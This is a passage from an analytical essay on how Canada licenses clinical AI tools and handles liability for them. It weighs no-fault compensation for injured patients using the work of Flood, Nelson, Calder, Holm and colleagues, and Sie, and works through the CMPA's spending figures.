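The federal Artificial Intelligence and Data Act might have covered some tools outside the licensing system. Amendments that the government proposed in 2023 would have included health-care AI but excluded the uses that define a medical device. After the bill died in 2025, much depended on the provinces. Ontario passed a law in 2024 that allows it to require public bodies, including hospitals, to disclose their use of AI and manage the risks, but the law left the details to regulations. Quebec requires organisations to tell people about decisions made entirely by automated processing and explain them on request,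 which does not help a patient whose doctor makes the final decision. All the other provinces and territories have endorsed shared principles on equity and safety in health AI, according to *Do world-wide policy initiatives for regulating health care related artificial intelligence*, but patients cannot enforce these principles.

Privacy concerns make better data harder to collect. Communities that governments and companies have mistreated may not want to share their records, yet software built without those records may serve them badly. Da Silva and colleagues would rather punish people who re-identify anonymous patients than block all access to the data. Ontario already had fines of up to $1 million for organisations that do this, but Henderson and colleagues noted that the fines apply only to wilful breaches. Da Silva and colleagues also wanted licensing to require compliance with international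 cybersecurity standards. Health Canada had issued cybersecurity guidance in 2019, but their proposal would have made compliance mandatory.

### Who watches a tool after it goes on sale

Makers and importers must report serious incidents to Health Canada. Hospitals must report a device failure or loss of effectiveness that killed or seriously harmed someone, or could do so if it happened again. Da Silva, Flood and Herder found that private clinics had no such duty, and that doctors had one only for certain custom-made devices. A family doctor who noticed that her software kept missing the same disease would therefore not have to report it. She might well not notice, since one wrong answer looks like bad luck and the pattern shows up only across many patients.

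Makers must also summarise what they know about a device's safety, every year for Classes III and IV and every two years for Class II. Da Silva and colleagues wanted Health Canada to add random audits. Instead, since January 1, 2026, the health minister has been able to attach conditions to a device licence at any time, such as a new study or long-term monitoring. The minister must first consider whether a less burdensome method would work, according to Pharma in Brief's *Agile licensing, risk, biologics and more* (2025). A Health Canada official told RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, that the department was already requiring makers of some higher-risk devices to check that their data held up in the wider Canadian population. The new power closes much of the legal gap. How much it protects patients will depend on how often Health Canada uses it, and in 2022 Flood and her co-authors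 doubted that its digital health staff had enough resources.

The medical colleges supervise doctors, not AI products. British Columbia's college, for example, has told doctors that AI does not replace their clinical reasoning. Henderson and colleagues suggested that colleges make digital literacy a condition of practising. That could help doctors ask which patients the developer tested a tool on, but they would still need someone else to do the testing.

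### What a licence is worth in court

A doctor or developer sued by a patient will probably point to the licence. Compliance with regulations is relevant to the standard of care but does not settle it. In *Ryan v. Victoria* (1999), the Supreme Court found railway companies negligent after a motorcyclist's tyre caught in a gap beside their tracks, even though the tracks met federal standards.

For clinical AI, a licence should count for more when a doctor relies on it than when the developer does. A doctor can reasonably assume that a licensed tool works roughly as its label describes, at least for the patients and purposes listed there. The developer has information that Health Canada never saw. For a Class II tool, this may include all the study results, so the licence is weak evidence that the developer was careful. A hospital that built its own tool would have no licence to rely on and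 would have to defend its own testing.

Licensing does not compensate injured patients. Health Canada can recall a tool, suspend its licence or seek a prosecution, which may protect future patients, but any fine goes to the government. Licensing would not help a patient like Ms. Lafrance get compensation if neither her doctor nor the software company had been negligent.

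## Compensating injured patients without proof of fault

If nobody was negligent, Ms. Lafrance can't get money through device licensing or a lawsuit. She might get it through no-fault compensation, an administrative scheme that pays injured patients without proof of negligence. New Zealand, where Flood grew up, has had such a scheme since 1974. Flood was writing about it 15 years before her first publications on AI, and her case for a Canadian version concerns medical injury in general.

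### From a limited trial to a full scheme

Flood was at first cautious about no-fault compensation. In the Toronto Star article *Should we try Kiwi model on no-fault medical error?*, Flood and Hardcastle (2006) wrote that New Zealanders cannot sue over a medical injury but get income support and rehabilitation instead. The scheme processed claims in 15 days on average, compared with five years or more for a lawsuit, and cost less than $30 million a year for four million people. But payments were modest even for catastrophic injuries, and people who had no income when they were hurt got no earnings-related support. Nobody had shown that the scheme made care safer or more dangerous. Flood and Hardcastle suggested a limited Canadian trial, perhaps in primary care teams, so that doctors, nurses and pharmacists could work together without fighting over liability.

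Flood and Thomas (2011), in *Canadian Medical Malpractice Law in 2011*, saw no "burning platform" for reform, but they worried that malpractice law failed to deter malpractice and that victims had poor access to justice. They proposed making malpractice law a more effective part of the effort to improve patient safety, which sounds more like repairing the law than replacing it.

In 2014, Flood said in Healthy Debate's *Is Canada's medical malpractice system working?* that New Zealand's system was not all "rainbows and ponies", because injured people get something but not very much. She also said that far too few Canadians sue their doctors, and that the difficulty of suing makes doctors less accountable. The CMPA pays the legal fees and settlements, and the fees doctors pay it do not rise after a claim.

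By 2021 this caution was gone, and Lee and colleagues urged one province to be the first to set up a no-fault scheme, without more consultations and perhaps using workers' compensation as a model.

Over these 15 years, Flood continued to hold that malpractice law compensates too few patients and deters too little carelessness, but her emphasis moved from making it easier to sue to replacing lawsuits altogether. Her earlier and later positions partly conflict. Flood and Thomas found no Canadian evidence that the threat of a lawsuit makes care less safe, whereas the 2021 paper cites researchers who think it discourages doctors from reporting errors. And if a shortage of lawsuits makes doctors less accountable, a scheme that replaces lawsuits needs some other way to hold them to account. The 2021 paper notes only that most no-fault countries leave malpractice to regulators. Two of Flood's three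 co-authors on that paper are physicians, so the change may not be entirely hers.

### How many patients, and how much for each

The case for reform in 2021 rested largely on numbers. Lee and colleagues began with an estimate that errors by health-care providers injure 100,000 Canadians a year. Patients start about 900 lawsuits against doctors, a number that has barely changed since 1988 although the CMPA's membership has doubled. About 38% of lawsuits end in payment, which makes 342 people, or 0.34% of the injured. (The abstract gives "less than 0.3%", which does not match.)

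The percentage is unreliable because it counts only lawsuits against doctors, while the 100,000 presumably includes injuries for which a hospital paid, and because not every error is negligent. The paper also cites an older study that found 185,000 serious adverse events (injuries caused by care rather than illness) a year in acute care and rated 37% of them highly preventable. The 342 payments would be 0.5% of those roughly 68,000 injuries. A year later, *Response to the Letter to the Editor* (Lee, Rowe and colleagues, 2022) cited an estimate that 2% of patients injured by physicians' negligence receive compensation. That is about six times the original percentage, but it would still leave nearly all of these patients uncompensated.

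The CMPA spent $662 million in 2017, of which $250 million went to patients and $168 million to legal costs. Administration takes about 18% of spending in Sweden's no-fault system, compared with 60% in American malpractice litigation. Lee and colleagues took 18% as an upper limit for Canada. At that rate, administration would cost $119 million and leave $543 million for patients, more than double what they received.

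The comparison overstates the case for no-fault compensation in at least two ways. About 16% of the CMPA's 2017 spending, or $106 million, went into its provision for outstanding claims, and some of that will presumably reach patients later. The CMPA also defends doctors before their medical colleges, and doctors would still need that help under a no-fault scheme. But patients who win a lawsuit pay their own lawyers, so they keep less than the full $250 million.

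Lee and colleagues did not divide these totals by the number of patients, but the division is simple. In 2017, $250 million shared among 342 successful claimants comes to about $730,000 each. If all 100,000 injured patients shared $543 million, each would get about $5,400, which is no use to the parents of a child who needs lifelong care. The average depends on how many people qualify:

| Patients sharing $543 million | Average payment |
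|---|---|
| 743 (about twice as many as now) | $730,000 |
| 1,368 (four times as many) | $397,000 |
| 2,052 (six times as many) | $265,000 |
| 10,000 (a tenth of the injured) | $54,300 |
| 100,000 (all of the injured) | $5,430 |

The rows for four and six times as many patients come from a 1997 American estimate, which Lee and colleagues cite, of how many people Colorado or Utah could have paid under no-fault without spending more. That would be a big improvement, but in Canada even six times as many is only about 2% of the 100,000. A scheme on the CMPA's budget would therefore have to turn most injured patients away or pay them very little.

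Existing schemes differ in which injuries they cover. According to Healthy Debate, Sweden pays when care did not meet an acceptable medical standard, while in New Zealand the doctor's skill is irrelevant. Lee and colleagues cited both countries as examples without choosing between their rules. They also did not say how much injured patients would be paid, or whether they could still sue.

### Accountability, hospitals and the welfare state

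In *Some Questions about No-Fault Reform of the Medical Liability System* (2021), Erin Nelson, a law professor at the University of Alberta, agreed that reform was overdue and that no-fault would pay many more people, but she worried about accountability. Some patients sue because they want the doctor to answer for a mistake, or want to protect the next patient. If regulators took over holding doctors accountable, the profession would largely decide for itself what counts as negligence, and doctors who can imagine making the same mistake might be reluctant to condemn a colleague. She also warned that successful claimants would get far less than in court, and that a scheme needs stable funding, which governments might not commit to.

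One of her suggestions was to combine no-fault compensation with lawsuits. Ontario does this for car accidents. Injured people can receive no-fault benefits and can also sue the driver at fault if their injuries are permanent and serious enough. A medical version could compensate most patients from a fund and let the worst injured sue. Nelson admitted that this might cost more than the present system.

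How much accountability Canada would lose without lawsuits is unclear. Most cases end before judgment, so very few patients get a public ruling on what their doctor did. But Doug Bell, then a senior CMPA official, told Healthy Debate that the medical colleges take judgments and settlements into account. A no-fault fund could send the colleges its own findings instead, but that would give doctors a reason to keep quiet about errors, and openness is supposed to be one of the advantages of no-fault.

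Replying for the CMPA, its chief executive complained in *Re: Canada's System of Liability Coverage in the Event of Medical Harm* (Calder, 2022) that Flood and her co-authors had left out hospitals and other health professionals. The criticism is fair because hospitals have their own liability coverage, so the 2021 calculation omits both money that a scheme could use and patients who are already compensated. This omission matters even more for clinical AI, where the hospital may be the main defendant.

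Calder also denied that the CMPA receives any taxpayer funding, since governments reimburse the doctors and not the association. Lee and colleagues replied that almost all the money is public, even if it passes through doctors first. "Almost all" is too strong, given what some doctors now pay out of their own pockets, but the public share is large. The 2021 paper put provincial payments at $1.85 billion over four years, while Calder put compensation to patients at $1.1 billion over five years.

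Her best argument was that in Sweden and New Zealand, compensation for a medical injury largely tops up a comprehensive package of welfare benefits that Canada does not have. Flood and her co-authors replied that New Zealand's social spending, as a share of its economy, is much closer to Canada's than to Sweden's. That doesn't quite answer her, because two countries can spend the same share and still differ in whether an injured person gets physiotherapy, home care and an income. Lee and colleagues had themselves pointed out that Canada's public system leaves out many rehabilitation services. A Canadian fund would have to pay for these, so $543 million would not go as far.

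Calder said that no-fault compensation would not improve safety, and Flood and her co-authors said that it does not compromise safety. These claims are compatible. The 2021 paper cites an evaluation of New Zealand's system that did not support the fear that doctors would become careless, but this finding is weaker than the proof of safer care that Flood was waiting for in 2006.

### Earlier Canadian proposals

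Robert Prichard recommended a no-fault scheme to Canada's deputy health ministers in 1990, after finding that more than half the money in the malpractice system went to litigation. He wanted to keep lawsuits as a deterrent and add a fund for serious avoidable injuries, and to let patients choose between the two. His proposal is close to Nelson's blend. It also deals with the division problem better than the 2021 paper does, because a fund that covers only serious injuries can afford to pay useful amounts.

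Nelson, citing Joan Gilmour's 2006 international comparison of tort law and patient safety, says the present system is slow and expensive. Lee and colleagues, citing a 2016 article by Elaine Gibson, say New Zealand's awards are lower but its system is fairer. By then, proposals for no-fault compensation in Canada had long been stalled. CMAJ reported in 2011 that many Canadian reports had called for a national scheme alongside the courts, but that injured patients had no lobby to demand one. A national scheme would also fall between federal and provincial responsibilities, which helps explain why Lee and colleagues wanted a single province to start.

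There were signs of interest in reforming medical liability in the years before Lee and colleagues' paper. In 2017, 79% of doctors voting at the Canadian Medical Association's annual council supported a review of the liability system, and Stephen Goudge delivered a review of medical liability to Ontario's health ministry. Quebec's medical college called for no-fault insurance in 2019. In early 2020, Alberta said it would limit what it reimbursed doctors for liability coverage, and Lee and colleagues thought this might push doctors there towards no-fault. But patients were still suing CMPA members in 2025.

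### Does AI strengthen the case?

Flood does not appear to have proposed no-fault compensation specifically for AI injuries. The 2021 paper never mentions AI. No title on the publication list in Queen's University's *Machine MD* is about compensation, and Da Silva and colleagues left it to judges to divide liability. A general scheme of the kind she supports would presumably cover patients harmed by software, but that is an inference from the 2021 paper.

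Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, three legal scholars in Manchester, did connect AI with no-fault compensation. Their 2021 paper, *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, covers only software that advises professionals. They imagined a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who sees a patient with chest pain. Her department tells her to use an AI system that, as far as she knows, is more accurate than the average cardiologist. The system gives a 76% likelihood of one condition, which fits the symptoms, so she starts treating it. The patient actually has a much less likely condition, for which that treatment is dangerous.

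The decision was formally hers, and by the usual standard she may be negligent if an emergency specialist would have got it right. But to her, overruling the system felt much like overruling a senior colleague on the phone. Holm and colleagues thought that doctors who over-rely on good software in this way are usually not negligent.

Hospitals will adopt AI when it makes fewer errors than doctors, so fewer patients should be harmed. But those who are harmed will find it harder to get compensation, because a doctor who follows a highly accurate tool is usually acting reasonably. Suppose a hospital misses 60 tumours a year, 10 of them through provable carelessness. New software cuts the total to 30, and in nearly all of those cases a careful doctor trusted a good tool, so almost none of the 30 patients can win a lawsuit.

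Holm and colleagues considered several ways to fix this within the law of fault and rejected them all. Strict product liability does not require carelessness, but it still requires a defect, and an occasional wrong answer does not make software defective. Another idea is to treat the software as a legal person and sue it for negligence, but a court would then need something to compare it with. Two systems might each detect 97% of cases of a cancer but miss different patients. If one catches a tumour that the other misses, that does not show the second is a bad system.

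Compensation under a no-fault scheme, as they described it, depends only on whether the outcome was unexpected and harmful. The patient with chest pain would qualify. Nobody would have to establish why the software was wrong, whether another system would have done better, or whether the doctor should have noticed, and the patient would not have to choose between suing the doctor, the hospital and the developer. This is an advantage because patients may struggle even to get information about how a product works, a problem that the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen raised in remarks reported on the website of Patient Safety Learning.

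Holm and colleagues conceded that patients would still have to prove something similar to causation. This is easy in the chest-pain case, where the treatment did the damage, but much harder when software misses an illness that then does the damage. If a child's heart stops after the SickKids predictor fails to raise an alarm, the fund still has to decide whether a warning would have saved her. It can use its own medical experts and a more generous test, which spares the family from having to argue the point.

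A scheme only for AI injuries would also treat similar patients differently. If two patients had the same tumour missed, one by a radiologist using software and the other by a radiologist working alone, only the first could claim from the fund. In 2006, Flood and Hardcastle pointed out a similar anomaly in a scheme for medical error, under which people injured by doctors would get no-fault compensation while people injured by engineers would have to sue. Holm and colleagues expected an AI scheme to cover more and more claims as the software spread, and perhaps to lead to a comprehensive scheme. The general scheme that Flood supports would not need to distinguish AI injuries from others.

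Peter Sie made a similar proposal in *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation* in October 2025, but he started from a very different position, a defence of traditional tort law. On the theory he follows, tort law exists to let the victim of a wrong hold the wrongdoer to account, so a patient who cannot show that anyone breached a duty has no claim, however badly she is hurt. He therefore opposes stretching tort law to make companies in the supply chain strictly liable. Instead, he would compensate patients through a programme like the American one for vaccine injuries, which Healthy Debate describes as a fund for rare but known side effects, financed by a small surcharge on vaccines.

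Sie does not want liability to deter the people who make and use medical AI, but Holm and colleagues want some pressure on developers. They suggest that the fund could pay the patient first and then take over her right to sue the manufacturer. The fund would face many of the same problems of proof as the patient. But it would have more money and would handle many claims about the same tool, so it might notice a pattern of errors that no single patient could.

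They left open who would finance the fund, mentioning the state, developers and manufacturers. If a Canadian province redirected the money that now supports the CMPA, taxpayers and doctors would be paying for developers' mistakes. A surcharge on each use of a tool would shift the cost to developers and their customers, but if the surcharge were the same for every tool, makers of good and bad tools would pay the same rate. Flood complained in 2014 that a doctor's CMPA fees don't rise after a claim, and the same objection would apply here. The surcharge could instead rise with a tool's record of claims, but the fund would then have to find out which injuries the software had caused, so it would do much of the investigation that the patient had been spared.
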